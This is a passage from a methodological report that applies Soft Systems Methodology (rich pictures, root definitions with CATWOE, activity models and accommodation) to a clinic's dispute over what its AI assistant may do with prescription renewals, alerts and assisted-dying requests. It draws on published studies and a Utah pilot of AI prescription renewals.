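Bronte-Stewart showed ten rich pictures to 118 postgraduate students, who rated each on ten scales, including how easy it was to understand. Ninety-seven were in the first week of their course and had never seen a rich picture. The other 21 were in their tenth week and had studied SSM. The newcomers rated a neat, uncluttered picture the easiest to understand and a busy, hand-drawn one the second hardest, while the students who knew SSM rated those two the other way round.

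The students had chosen their own courses, so the two groups may have had different tastes from the start. They also rated how easy the pictures seemed, and nobody checked whether they had understood them. Still, an engineer who joins the clinic's project later may be baffled by a crowded picture that seems obvious to everyone who was in the room.

Bell, Berg and Morse (2019), in *Towards an Understanding of Rich Picture Interpretation*, developed a systematic way to read rich pictures. They used four pictures from a 2002 workshop in Lebanon, where about 30 local professionals, officials and members of voluntary organisations, three quarters of them men, had discussed the future of the coast. The participants worked in four groups and had about an hour to draw. Long afterwards, the researchers divided each picture into nine segments, listed the themes they found, and compared these with what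 the participants had said at the time.

All four groups complained of poor regulation, three felt cut off from decisions, and only one raised the lack of technical progress in farming and fishing. Bell and colleagues point out that an issue only one group mentions may still be important, perhaps because that group knows something the others don't. This is another reason to let each party at the clinic draw separately.

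The researchers also admit that an analyst can see connections that are not there (apophenia), and they suggest using several analysts or asking the participants to do the analysis. They interpreted the pictures themselves, with the makers' comments in front of them, so the study cannot show whether two strangers would find the same themes in a picture. A related paper by Berg, Bell and Morse, *Using rich pictures outside of soft systems methodology*, recommends recording what the makers say about their picture and analysing the two together, which the clinic should also do.

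That paper also describes a 2017 study by Just and Berg that is closely relevant to permissions. Sixteen parents of autistic children drew what worried them about the internet and what they did to protect their children, then discussed the drawings. In the recorded discussion, the researchers counted 103 mentions of worries and 69 of protections. The parents had drawn something for 59 of the worries but only 28 of the protections. They had drawn something for 6 of the 21 mentions of monitoring, such as checking what a child was doing online.

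If these parents are typical, people at the clinic will readily draw a patient taking the wrong tablets, but not a doctor who checks one renewal in twenty every month. Permissions consist largely of safeguards like that check, so once the drawings are up, the practitioner should ask about safeguards aloud and write down the answers.

None of these studies dealt with a dispute over an AI system. Many of the participants were students, and the parents were all on the same side. Nobody had to draw in front of an opponent who could make decisions about their medicine. The researchers did not check whether the pictures led to better decisions, or whether a questionnaire would have revealed as much. The case for using rich pictures at the clinic therefore rests mainly on practitioners' experience.

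### Two pictures of the clinic assistant

Suppose three doctors and five members of the patients' group draw their pictures on separate afternoons. The practitioner asks both groups to show what happens when a patient contacts the assistant and what worries them about it.

The doctors' picture shows a doctor at a desk in the middle of the sheet. The assistant is a machine with a funnel on top for patients' messages and a conveyor belt that carries prescriptions to the desk. The doctor has one hand on a lever that stops the belt, with a blood-test tube and a question mark beside the lever. A judge looks over her shoulder. At the edge of the paper, the supplier's hand reaches into the back of the machine with a screwdriver. One corner shows the empty reception desk at night, with a red-flagged message in a tray. Another shows a doctor and a patient talking about assisted dying behind a closed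 door, with the machine outside. The patients waiting for their tablets are a row of small heads at the far end of the belt.

The patients' group started its picture with a kitchen table that has an empty pill bottle on it and a calendar with four days crossed out. It drew the assistant as a phone with a kind face and very large ears. A much smaller doctor, holding a rubber stamp, stands behind a long queue. One line runs from the phone to a doctor sitting up at night with a lamp on, and another runs to a relative with two faces, one worried and one angry. The group could not agree about alerts, so it drew the same patient twice, once in an ambulance looking relieved and once with a zip across her mouth. At the bottom, someone very ill lies in bed at three in the morning and talks to the phone because nobody else is awake.

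A questionnaire on the three permissions would have shown who supports and who opposes each one. By comparing the pictures, the practitioner can find several disagreements behind those answers:

- The doctors believe that a signature is the moment when someone stops to ask a question. The patients believe it is a rubber stamp. The two sides would answer "Should a doctor approve each renewal?" differently partly because they have different acts in mind.
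- The doctors worry about what happens after a patient gets the wrong tablets, and the patients about the days without any. Neither picture shows the other danger clearly.
- To the doctors, the assistant is office equipment that delivers messages, so an alert is a faster delivery. To the patients it is a listener, so an alert could be a betrayal.
- The patients think that a doctor sees flagged messages at night. The doctors know that the messages may wait in a tray until morning. Some patients may therefore oppose alerts because they think that help already comes.
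- The doctors have drawn nobody at the receiving end of an alert, while the patients have drawn a relative who might be dangerous.
- For the doctors, a conversation about assisted dying takes place in a consulting room. The patients have drawn someone who has already started it, alone, with the assistant.

The clinic can settle some of this from its records, which should show how often doctors query or change a renewal before signing it and how long flagged messages wait. The records can't settle whether an alert is a delivery or a betrayal, because that depends on worldview. A better questionnaire could have asked about all six points, but only if its author already knew about them.

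When the practitioner puts the pictures side by side, a doctor corrects the one about the night, and a patient asks the doctors to add the four days without tablets. Neither picture includes a disabled person who cannot get enough care at home. The disability-rights group would have to draw that person itself, perhaps as a patient in bed with a months-long queue for a care worker on one side and an assistant that answers immediately on the other.

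### Signs that a picture has gone wrong

The most likely fault in a picture of an AI deployment is that it shows the AI as just a box labelled "AI" with arrows going in and out. This is easy to spot because nobody can use the picture to explain what happens to a particular message. The remedy is to ask the group what the assistant reads, what it can do without asking anyone, who receives what it produces, and who can change it. The group doesn't need to know how the model works inside. When people don't know an answer, they should draw a question mark, since what they don't know is part of the situation.

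The practitioner may also present inferences as the participants' views. For example, the practitioner might notice that the doctors often mention lawsuits, and draw them hiding behind a judge. The doctors would probably object, but people who are polite or afraid of the practitioner's client might not. So it is a bad sign if people correct nothing in a picture of themselves, or if nobody can remember who mentioned an item in it. Patching's rule was to show opinions only when their source can be identified, or when there is a sound argument to put in their place. A simple way to apply this rule is to draw inferences in a different colour from the rest of the picture and ask the people concerned whether each one is true.

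Finally, one person may do all the drawing. Berg and colleagues note that symbols which seem upside down probably come from someone on the other side of the paper. If five people stood around a table and everything is the right way up from one side, one of them may have drawn it all. That person didn't necessarily dominate the group. Both groups in Berg's test of the key chose one person to draw and felt that they had worked well together. The practitioner can check by asking someone who did not draw to explain the picture. If that person keeps turning to the one who drew it, the practitioner should hand out more pens and let the others start again on a new sheet.

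## Writing a root definition for each opposing view

The doctors' and patients' pictures show half a dozen disagreements, which is too many to discuss at once. People who use SSM therefore take one view at a time and write it down as a root definition, a sentence or two describing a purposeful system as seen from one declared worldview. They later turn each definition into an activity model, which they use to question what happens now. A vague definition raises no useful questions, so most of the technique consists of checks against vagueness.

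### What, how and why

The basic form is PQR: do P, by means of Q, in order to help achieve R. P is what the system does, Q is how, and R is why. Checkland and Poulter start with a system to paint the garden fence, which gives only P. In their fuller version, a householder paints the fence by hand to improve the look of the property. A reader of this version can ask whether the householder should hire somebody, or whether the neighbours would call it an improvement.

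The writer must be able to defend Q as a plausible way of doing P. Checkland and Poulter would not accept a system that defines health-care needs only by asking patients for their views, presumably because patients may have undiagnosed illnesses. Even a plausible Q can be worth questioning. Checkland gives the example of communicating by letter. Anyone who writes this down has to think about why they are communicating and how soon the message must arrive, and may decide to send an email instead.

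PQR also helps people notice when they are answering different questions. Checkland imagines a tennis club committee whose chair asks whether to hold the annual fête at all, after last year's rain and unruly bikers. The first member to reply offers to run the cake stall as usual. In a meeting about the clinic assistant, somebody could just as easily start listing suitable tablets before the group has agreed why anyone would want automatic renewals.

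### One thing in two states

Every root definition describes a transformation, in which an entity enters the system and leaves it in a different state. For example, an unpainted fence becomes a painted one. The entity can be abstract, such as a town's health needs, which go from unmet to met.

According to Checkland, the most common mistake is to confuse the entity being changed with the resources that people use to change it. Beginners learn that writing "need for X" becomes "need for X met" is always technically correct. They then slip and write that the need for food becomes food, which is impossible because food is a resource for meeting the need.

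*Reflections on CATWOE, a Soft Systems Methodology Technique for Systems Design* (Bergvall-Kåreborn, Mirijamdotter and Basden, 2003) points out that the formula is almost a tautology, because X appears on both sides. The formula also assumes people already know what they want, so it doesn't help a group that knows only that something is wrong.

They also report Mathiassen and Nielsen's objection that some work maintains things rather than transforming them. Their example was a hospital that put six surgical departments under one central unit. Describing this as turning "unmanaged" resources into "managed" ones was misleading, because people had already been managing them, some well and some badly.

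When one of the clinic's doctors reads a repeat prescription and signs it unchanged, an onlooker sees no transformation, only a delay. The doctors can answer that the prescription has changed in one respect, because somebody has considered whether it still suits the patient. If they think this is the point of signing, their definition should name it as the output.

### The CATWOE checklist

CATWOE is a list of six elements to look for in a root definition. It dates from the 1970s, when Checkland and his colleagues checked a range of earlier definitions for missing elements. Checkland reported that the analysis suffered whenever one was missing.

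| Letter | Element | What the writer names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | Customers | The system's beneficiaries or victims |
| A | Actors | The people who would carry out the transformation |
| T | Transformation | The entity, before and after |
| W | Worldview | The assumptions that make the transformation meaningful |
| O | Owners | Whoever could stop or change the system |
| E | Environmental constraints | Whatever the system takes as given, such as a law or a budget |

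The word "customers" makes people think of buyers and forget victims. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues prefer "beneficiary" and "victim". In 1979 Checkland warned against naming people whom the system affects only very indirectly. They reply that indirect effects often decide whether a system succeeds, and cite the French railways' ticketing system, which affected ticket-office staff and trade unions as well as passengers. Their advice seems better for deciding an AI system's permissions. If an assistant alerts a patient's family, and the patient's friend then stops confiding in the assistant, the alert has affected the friend very indirectly, and the logs won't show what she chose not to write.

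"Owner" causes similar trouble, because people look for a legal owner. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues give the example of a famous restaurant. Its proprietor has the formal power to close it, but its chef has the informal power to ruin it by leaving, so a writer who wants to know what could stop the restaurant should list both as owners.

Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues divide constraints into determinative ones, which nature imposes, and normative ones, which people have set and could change. This distinction is more useful than just writing "time and resources", as people tend to do. A patient who suddenly stops certain tablets will become ill whatever the clinic decides, so that constraint is determinative. The number of doctors at the clinic feels just as fixed to anyone planning next week's appointments, but it is normative because somebody chose it.

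### Two senses of worldview

Brian Wilson, the control engineer from the Lancaster programme, uses W, the worldview, to mean only the belief that Q achieves P. *Soft Systems Methodology (SSM)* (2025), a short guide from the Institute for Systems Engineering (IfSE) with Wilson as lead author, defines a prison as a system to control the interaction between offenders and the public by overseeing permitted contact. The worldview in that definition is the belief that overseeing contact (Q) will control the interaction (P).

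The same guide also uses W for people's views on what a prison is for, such as punishment, security or rehabilitation. Here, "worldview" means a moral outlook. A prison could find out whether overseeing contact controls it by counting the forbidden meetings and messages that got through, but no such count can settle what a prison is for.

In 1986, Checkland and Davies tried to clarify the term "Weltanschauung" by distinguishing three levels: the assumptions that make a definition meaningful, the view of the situation that makes the definition relevant, and general beliefs about the social world. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues find these levels confusing in practice. For a dispute about permissions, it is probably enough to write down a belief about the means and a moral outlook.

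The worldview in each root definition should be specific. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues often meet worldviews such as "organized provision of health care is feasible and desirable", from which a reader learns almost nothing. They recommend asking why somebody believes organized care would improve people's health, and why better health is desirable.

### Measures of performance

The writer should also decide how anyone would judge the system. Checkland and Poulter always use three measures, which they illustrate with a headache tablet:

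- Efficacy is whether the transformation works. The tablet is efficacious if the headache goes.
- Efficiency is whether it uses as few resources as possible. The tablet is inefficient if it costs too much or takes hours to work.
- Effectiveness is whether it helps to achieve the longer-term aim, R. The tablet is ineffective if the headache was a sign of something serious that the patient has now ignored.

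These measures are independent, so automatic renewals could be quick and cheap while the hours they save go to paperwork. A writer can add other measures, including ethicality, which is whether the transformation is morally right. Adding ethicality lets people object to a system that works well, but it will not bring them closer to agreement, because they will answer from their own moral outlooks.

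### Definitions that cross departments

A primary-task definition covers an activity that the organisation already has a department or section for. An issue-based definition cuts across departments or sections. In their early studies, Checkland's team wrote only primary-task definitions, such as one of a production system for a company with a production department. Later they worked with a petrochemical company whose research department got on badly with other departments, and they modelled a system to innovate in the petrochemical industry. Some of the modelled activities were going on in research, production or marketing, and others were not happening anywhere.

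The distinction is not absolute, because the company could have set up an innovation department. Checkland and Poulter recommend using both kinds of definition. For almost any study, they suggest including an issue-based definition of a system that allocates resources, because people nearly always argue about how to allocate them.

At the clinic, renewing prescriptions is a primary task. "A system to decide which patients get a doctor's attention" would be issue-based, and would involve reception, the doctors, the manager and the assistant. Working through this definition might show that the clinic already rations doctors' time by making people wait, although nobody chose this as a policy.

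### Repairing a faulty definition

Suppose the manager first writes, "A system in which the assistant uses medical records and doctors' time to produce renewals safely and quickly for everyone."

Records and doctors' time are resources. The system takes a repeat prescription from due to ready for collection. "For everyone" implies that the system has no victims. The definition omits the reason for the system, who runs it, and who could stop it. "Safely and quickly" combines two views, since the doctors would accept a delay to keep a check that the manager would drop to save time.

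The repaired version is the manager's entry in the list below. The manager cares about safety, but the entry leaves out "safely" because the doctors' definition emphasizes safety more.

### Four definitions of the clinic assistant

Each party describes the assistant it would like to have:

- **Clinic manager:** a system, owned by the manager, to make repeat prescriptions ready at the pharmacy on the day they are due, by having the assistant renew any that meet rules a doctor has approved in advance, in order to give doctors more time for the patients who need them.
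- **Doctors:** a system, owned and run by the clinic's doctors, to establish whether each repeat prescription still suits the patient, by having a doctor review it with notes that the assistant has prepared, in order to protect patients from outdated treatment.
- **Patients' group:** a system, owned by the clinic and its patients, to get patients help with their illness that they have agreed to, by having the assistant answer at any hour and pass on what they tell it only with their consent, in order to let people with long-term illnesses run their own lives.
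- **Disability-rights group:** a system, owned by the clinic with a veto for disabled patients' representatives, to find and fill gaps in the care of patients who ask to die, by having staff visit each of them and keeping the assistant out of preparing requests, in order to ensure that nobody dies for want of care.

| | Clinic manager | Doctors | Patients' group | Disability-rights group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
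| Beneficiaries | Doctors, and patients waiting to see one | Patients whose treatment should change | People with long-term illnesses | Disabled patients without enough care |
| Victims | Patients who fit the rules but needed a doctor | Patients who run out of tablets while they wait | Patients in danger who do not consent to an alert | Dying patients who cannot prepare a request alone |
| Actors | The doctor who approves the rules; office staff who handle exceptions | The doctor who reviews each prescription | Staff who respond to patients, day and night | Staff who visit patients and arrange care |
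| Transformation | Prescriptions, from due to ready | Prescriptions, from unreviewed to reviewed | Patients, from waiting for help to receiving it | Patients' care, from inadequate to adequate |
| Worldview: belief about the means | Written rules will pick out the renewals that need a doctor | A doctor who reviews every renewal will notice outdated treatment | Patients will confide in an assistant that keeps their secrets | Many people who ask to die will want to live if their care improves |
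| Worldview: moral outlook | Doctors' time should go to those who need it most | Someone answerable should make every clinical decision | Patients should decide who knows about their lives | Society owes people care before it offers them help to die |
| Owners | The manager | The doctors | The manager; patients, who could stop using the assistant | The clinic and disabled patients' representatives |
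| Constraints | The number of doctors; the law on prescribing | The law on prescribing; professional standards | The law on confidentiality; staff working hours | The law that permits assisted dying |

In the row for victims, the two sides of the dispute over alerts name different people. Under the patients' group's definition, the victim is someone in danger who is too confused or frightened to consent, and who may not get help as a result. The members who want alerts would make that person the beneficiary, and their victim would be the woman whose violent husband is her next of kin. Both sides can accept that both people exist, but they disagree about which of them the clinic should be more willing to fail.

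For renewals, the manager and the doctors each name themselves as the owner. Each is partly right, because the manager can cancel the contract and the doctors can refuse to approve any rules. A permission has to state who can withdraw it, so they have to resolve this. Neither listed the supplier, which could also stop the renewals with an update.

The argument about assisted dying depends on what people take as fixed. If disabled patients will never get enough care at home, an assistant that helps them request assisted dying may seem kind to people with few options. The disability-rights group did not list the shortage of care as a constraint, because it thinks the shortage results from funding decisions and that the assistant would make those decisions easier to accept. The group may well be right, but the clinic doesn't fund home care, so it may have little choice but to treat the shortage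 as a constraint, even though a government could end it.

Evidence could help with the row on means. The clinic could apply the manager's rules on paper to last year's renewals and count how many of the prescriptions that doctors changed would have been renewed without review. That would test the manager's belief, and the same records would show how often a review changes anything. The disability-rights group's belief could also be tested, but that would take years and require care that patients cannot currently get. In every case, people would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, which may be as hard for the clinic as for the two sides in Utah.

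### Whether the assistant is an actor

Checkland and Poulter define the actors in CATWOE as the people who do the activities, and IfSE defines them as individuals. Taken literally, these definitions make the assistant part of Q, the means, like the brush in the fence example.

But unlike the householder's brush, the assistant can work without anyone using it. Under the manager's definition, it would read a record, apply the rules and send off a prescription at two in the morning without anyone knowing. If an actor is whoever performs the transformation, the assistant is the actor, and a definition that names only a doctor is misleading.

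Listing the assistant as an actor makes it obvious that nobody checks the renewal. It also invites people to blame the assistant when something goes wrong, although an assistant can't lose a medical licence or pay compensation. Listing it as an instrument forces the writer to find a person using it. That person might be a doctor who approved the rules in March and hasn't seen a renewal since. She would then take the blame for decisions she had no chance to make.

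It seems best to keep the rule that actors are people, but also to ask whether each person named could have noticed a mistake and stopped it before it reached the patient. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, the answer was yes for every renewal. In the last phase, when physicians review only a sample, the answer is no for most patients.

If the answer is no, the doctor is responsible for the rules but not for each renewal. Whoever decided that the clinic could do without a check is responsible for the lack of one. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues suggest explaining ownership in terms of authority and responsibility, which fits this case well. A manager who wants to own automatic renewals would have to accept that leaving out the check was their decision. A court might assign responsibility differently, but the manager should think about this before signing.

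Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues also notice that published studies rarely vary the actors, and so miss the question of what knowledge the work requires. The manager might think a renewal requires only what is in the record. The doctors might say it also requires knowing the patient, or at least knowing what patients tend to leave out.

### Keeping to one worldview

Each root definition should express one worldview. If a definition contains two, as "safely and quickly" did, nobody can tell which belief a disagreement comes from. Each side has its own definition, so no definition has to be fair to the other side.

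Separate root definitions still work for people with mixed views, because each one describes a view rather than a person. Checkland and Poulter find conflicting worldviews even within one individual. A doctor may insist that every prescription needs a signature, but by Friday evening wish the assistant would act without waiting for one. She can then recognise herself in both the manager's definition and the doctors'. That is useful to know, because she might accept automatic renewals for a short list of drugs.

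The patients' group needs a second definition for the same reason. Members who want alerts might ask for a system to get help to patients in danger, by having the assistant contact an emergency service, in order to keep those patients alive to make their own decisions. A single definition covering both halves of the group would need a phrase like "appropriate confidentiality", which would hide the disagreement.

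A harder objection is that a party may reject the definition someone else has written for it. If the practitioner had described the disability-rights group's aim as stopping disabled people from choosing assisted dying, the group would probably have called this a caricature, since it wants people to have care before they face that choice. Checkland warns that we can never be sure what another person is thinking, and that their words do not necessarily reveal it.

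SSM can still use a definition that nobody accepts, because its purpose is to provoke questions. Checkland and Poulter even recommend trying some outrageous ones when a study becomes dull. But if the clinic later records that a clause is there to meet the disability-rights group's concern, the concern had better be one the group actually has. So each party should correct and sign its own definition:

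1. The practitioner drafts it from the party's picture and interviews, and notes who said what.
2. The party changes it in private. If members disagree, they write two.
3. A spokesperson signs and dates a statement that this is a fair account of a view the party holds. Signing does not commit the party to accepting the system or any permission.
4. If the party refuses to sign, the practitioner may keep the definition as a prompt for discussion but removes the party's name.

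In the first draft of the root definition for the clinic's patients' group, patients were promised "any help they have agreed to". One member noticed that this would include help with a request to die. The group had never taken a position on that, so it limited the promise to help with patients' illnesses. Without this check, the practitioner would have recorded the group as supporting the third permission.

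People may sign a root definition without sharing its aim. Checkland describes managers who all agree that a new product's poor sales are a problem, though some privately hope it fails so they can have its budget. The clinic manager may sign a definition about giving doctors more time but care mainly about the cost of temporary staff.

People who are absent also cannot sign a definition of their view. Weaver, Herron and colleagues (2026), in *Declaring Worldviews in SSM for Sustainability & Community Learning*, argue that the worldview a study declares depends heavily on who takes part and what they consider relevant, so some worldviews are marginalized. They want studies to represent those who are not present, including future generations and nature. At the clinic, the practitioner could write a definition on behalf of dying patients who want help with a request, ask a palliative-care nurse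 or one of these patients at home to correct it, and clearly note who made the corrections.

### Letting an AI write the definitions

In March 2025 a systems researcher asked xAI's chatbot Grok 3 to write root definitions for the different parties to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The researcher had begun by testing whether Grok could explain SSM and two related ideas. Grok then proposed a thought experiment applying SSM to a historical case, which gave the researcher the idea of trying a current conflict. Grok produced a range of definitions with their CATWOE elements, and the researcher refined one with Grok and developed it into an activity model.

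The resulting paper, which a journal accepted in December 2025, concludes that people now need to know only how to use such models to ask good questions, not how to produce them.

This is believable as far as the form goes. A chatbot that can write a PQR sentence with all six CATWOE elements could save a practitioner some drafting, and could probably spot that medical records are a resource. The saving is small, though, since Checkland thinks building a model should take about 20 minutes. Much of the benefit comes from doing the work. Checkland and Poulter want the people in the situation to do the study themselves where possible, and the patients' group discovered that it had no position on assisted dying only because its members argued over a phrase.

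The greater risk is that the chatbot attributes views to people who never stated them. The Ukraine exercise was a conversation between one researcher and one chatbot, so nobody from any party to the war corrected the definitions. A model can at least learn from the speeches and demands that governments at war publish. A patients' group at a clinic doesn't publish such material, so a model would have to guess its views from what it has learned about patients in general.

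Research suggests that language models are poor at guessing how members of a group would answer a survey. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's answers with the results of American opinion polls. Replacing the entire demographic identity given to the model moved its answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards what the new group thought. Racial identities had the weakest effect. The paper warns against presenting a model's guess about a group as that group's view.

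Wang and colleagues identified two more specific faults, which *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises. The model tends to describe a group, especially a marginalised one, as an outsider would, and it makes the group look more uniform than it is. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) considers the reply that a manageable simulation needs some simplification, but still concludes that such simplification can misinform policy.

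That reply is stronger in SSM, where every root definition simplifies on purpose. Portraying a group as uniform still does harm if it hides the need for a second definition, as it would with a patients' group split over alerts. Portraying a group as outsiders see it is worse. For example, a model might well write that the disability-rights group believes life is sacred, because outsiders often assume this, when the group's argument is about care.

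Asking the model to play each party more faithfully may not help. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that the models that stayed closest to their assigned characters produced the most polarised populations. It also reports that only 35% of 63 studies using such characters mentioned representativeness. These studies tested survey answers and simulated populations rather than root definitions, so a model might do better at stating a party's purpose, particularly if it is given the party's own words.

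The clinic's practitioner could use a chatbot in that way, giving it the notes from one party's interviews, with the party's permission, and asking it to show which remark each phrase of the definition is based on. The chatbot should leave the two worldview rows blank for the party to fill in. Otherwise, people who are tired, ill or unsure of themselves may accept a fluent paragraph about their beliefs because it sounds better than anything they would have written.

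## Using activity models to structure the debate

The clinic's parties have each signed a one-sentence root definition, but they can argue about these definitions without looking closely at what the clinic does. People who use SSM therefore expand each definition into an activity model, a linked set of activities that would carry it out. For each activity, they then ask what happens in the real situation.

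Checkland explains that an activity model does not represent anything in the real situation, so nobody can validate it the way an operational researcher has to validate a model of a factory. The researcher might feed in the last six months' inputs and check that the result is close to what the factory produced. A good activity model follows from its root definition and leads people to ask questions they would otherwise have missed.

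### Building a model from the doctors' definition

Checkland and Poulter suggest starting with three groups of activities: those that deal with the entity before it changes, those that change it, and those that deal with the result. In their example of painting a garden fence, someone prepares the bare wood, paints it, and judges whether the property looks better. Whoever is building the model then draws an arrow from each activity to any that depends on it, for example from buying the paint to applying it.

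Checkland and Poulter aim for seven activities in a model, give or take two. The psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about that many items in mind at once. Checkland and Poulter find that people can think about a model of this size as a whole, though they do not insist that Miller was right. If an activity needs more detail, the builder can write a root definition for it and give it its own model. In more than 100 studies, they never had to go more than two levels down.

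Every model also needs three activities for monitoring and control, because a system that cannot detect and correct its own failures will not survive a change in its surroundings.

The clinic's doctors defined a system to establish whether each repeat prescription still suits the patient. Their model might look like this, with phrases from the definition in the last column:

| No. | Activity | Depends on | Where it comes from |
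| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agree what would make a repeat prescription unsuitable | None | "still suits the patient" |
| 2 | List the prescriptions that are due | None | "each repeat prescription" |
| 3 | Find out what has changed for each patient | 1, 2 | "still suits the patient" |
| 4 | Have the assistant prepare notes | 3 | "notes that the assistant has prepared" |
| 5 | Set aside doctors' time for reviews | 2 | "run by the clinic's doctors" |
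| 6 | Have a doctor review each prescription with the notes | 1, 4, 5 | "by having a doctor review it" |
| 7 | Continue, change or stop the treatment | 6 | "protect patients from outdated treatment" |
| 8 | Decide how to judge the system | None | Monitoring and control |
| 9 | Monitor activities 1 to 7 | 1–8 | Monitoring and control |
| 10 | Correct whatever is going wrong | 9 | Monitoring and control |

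The builder checks that every phrase in the definition leads to something in the model, and that every activity traces back to the definition or its CATWOE elements. Suppose the doctors' first draft ended with "send the signed prescription to the pharmacy". That is what happens at the clinic now, but the definition does not mention pharmacies. The draft also has no activity for acting on a problem once a doctor notices it, so it would not protect anyone from outdated treatment. Replacing the pharmacy activity with "continue, change or stop the treatment" fixes both faults.

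Checkland and Poulter call a model that passes these checks "defensible" rather than "correct", because competent people read the same words differently. One doctor might take "review" to mean reading the notes, and another, phoning the patient. They would build somewhat different models, and the clinic would learn that its doctors disagree about what a review is.

Checkland advises reading a model by starting with the activities that depend on no others. In the doctors' model, one of these is agreeing what would make a prescription unsuitable. If the doctors have never agreed on this, two of them could sign the same prescription after checking it for different things.

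### Questioning what happens now

The most common way to use a model is to list its activities in a table and answer the same few questions about each. In the table below, the three rows from the doctors' model relate to renewals, and the three from models of the patients' group's two definitions relate to alerts.

| Permission | Activity | Does it happen now? | Who does it? | Who else could? | How do people judge it? |
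| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Renewals | Agree what would make a prescription unsuitable | No. Each doctor has their own idea. | Nobody | The doctors together, with a pharmacist | They do not |
| 1. Renewals | Find out what has changed for the patient | Partly. Nobody asks the patient. | The assistant, from the record | The assistant, by asking the patient; a pharmacist | They do not |
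| 1. Renewals | Have a doctor review each prescription | A doctor signs each one, but may not read it closely. | The doctor on duty | A pharmacist; the assistant, for some drugs | By days waited. Nobody has counted how many prescriptions doctors change. |
| 2. Alerts | Find out whom a patient would want contacted | No. The record only lists a next of kin. | Nobody | Reception; the assistant | They do not |
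| 2. Alerts | Recognise that a patient is in danger | Yes | The assistant | A nurse on call | By the supplier's own tests |
| 2. Alerts | Get help to the patient | Not reliably at night | The patient, by ringing the emergency number; staff in the morning | A nurse on call; an emergency service; a relative | Nobody has counted how long flagged messages wait. |

The column on who else could do the work is the most useful here. Until now, the argument about alerts was only about whether the assistant should contact somebody outside the clinic. Nobody's root definition included an on-call nurse who reads flagged messages at night. The argument about renewals left out pharmacists, although in Utah they can refer any AI-generated refill to a physician at the company, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

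SSM users often call this stage a "comparison". Checkland and Poulter think the word is dangerous if people take it to mean that the model is perfect and the situation falls short of it. The doctors' model follows from one worldview, and a patient who has gone four days without tablets may not want the clinic to be more like it.

People should compare a proposal with what really happens rather than with an ideal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) did this when it considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew a prescription. At the clinic, people should likewise compare an automatic renewal with whatever a tired doctor actually does when signing a renewal on a Friday.

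Groups usually have the most difficulty deciding how to judge an activity. In Utah's early figures, for example, the first physician did not approve 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed those, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of everything the AI recommended. The failure rate is therefore 9% if one physician's doubt counts as a failure, but 3% if both must have doubts. The clinic should define failure before it counts anything, so that people can't choose whichever rate suits their side.

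A table does not suit every group. Checkland and Poulter sometimes put the models on flip charts around the room and let people refer to them as they talk. They also worked with a chemical company that treated every plant start-up as if it were its first. They modelled a system to start up a new plant, wrote a story of how the start-up would go, and compared it with the company's stories, which were mostly about delays and mistakes. The clinic could do the same with a single flagged message by writing down what would happen between midnight and noon under each of the patients' two definitions.

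### Changes that are desirable and feasible

The participants now look for changes that are arguably desirable and culturally feasible. A change is arguably desirable if someone can make a case for it from one of the models, even if others dislike it. It is culturally feasible if the people concerned could make the change in practice.

Letting the assistant renew everything with no checks is desirable on the manager's model, but not feasible as long as the doctors can refuse responsibility. Hiring another doctor to review every prescription the same day might please everyone, but the clinic cannot afford it. As a third option, the assistant could renew drugs on a list the doctors approve, and a doctor could check a random share of those renewals within one working day. Patients would not wait, the manager would save some of the doctors' time, and the doctors would keep control of the list.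 The practitioner should also record the rejected options, because people sometimes call an option "not feasible" only because somebody powerful objected to it.

A change may need what Checkland and Poulter call enabling action, which is separate work that makes people willing to accept the change. When they first worked in the National Health Service in the early 1970s, no proposal in an acute hospital succeeded without the senior consultants' support. Checkland also describes a health authority chairman, Peter Wood, who spent several years preparing consultants for a new clinical information system because they suspected managers would use it to control them. At the clinic, the doctors may want written confirmation from their insurer before they approve any list.

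Checkland and Poulter also distinguish changes to structures, processes and attitudes. People in charge can often change a structure by decree, and British governments have restructured the health service more than 20 times since 1948. New processes are harder to work out, and nobody can be sure how to change an attitude. The clinic's manager could announce sample checks tomorrow, but they would achieve little if the doctors regarded them as a chore.

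### Accommodation rather than consensus

Checkland and Poulter call the common belief that SSM aims at consensus a "remarkable and fundamental error". They find it remarkable because the original books are clear on the point, and fundamental because people with different worldviews will seldom come to agree on anything they care about. Such people can often reach an accommodation instead, which usually means somebody compromises or gives way.

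Checkland and Poulter's most dramatic example of an accommodation comes from the British coal industry. During long and bitter strikes, members of the miners' union still went down the pits every day to keep the pumps running, because a flooded mine is lost. (Checkland and Poulter date these strikes to the 1970s, but the year-long one they mention was in 1984–85.) The union and the Coal Board were still fighting over pay, but neither could accept the destruction of the industry. So an accommodation can cover one part of a dispute and leave the rest unresolved. It may also be temporary, since Checkland and Poulter add that political action destroyed the industry some years later.

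Their other example is a company that both published and printed magazines. The publishers, who were media people, quarrelled constantly with the printers, who were technologists, about where to print. The printers treated a competitor's magazine like one of the company's own, and nobody had defined how free the publishers were to use outside printers. Merging the two operations was not an option. After a debate with models on the walls, the company set up a small central unit to handle such issues, staffed part-time by people from both sides. The two sides had reached an accommodation about how to decide without first agreeing on the right answer. The chief executive hoped that working together would help each side see the other's point of view, but Checkland and Poulter give no evidence that it did.

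Utah has since done something similar. After the medical board protested, the state and the board set up a joint working group that meets regularly to discuss proposed pilots. The group's existence doesn't show that the board has changed its mind about renewals.

A practitioner who wants consensus has a reason to keep pressing the last person who disagrees. That person may eventually stop objecting without being persuaded, and the minutes will record an agreement that does not exist. A practitioner who wants an accommodation can record the objection and ask what the person who raised it could live with.

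### An overlap model for renewals

Checkland and Poulter give no formal test for whether an accommodation exists. The following model is original to this report, though it resembles what negotiators call a zone of possible agreement.

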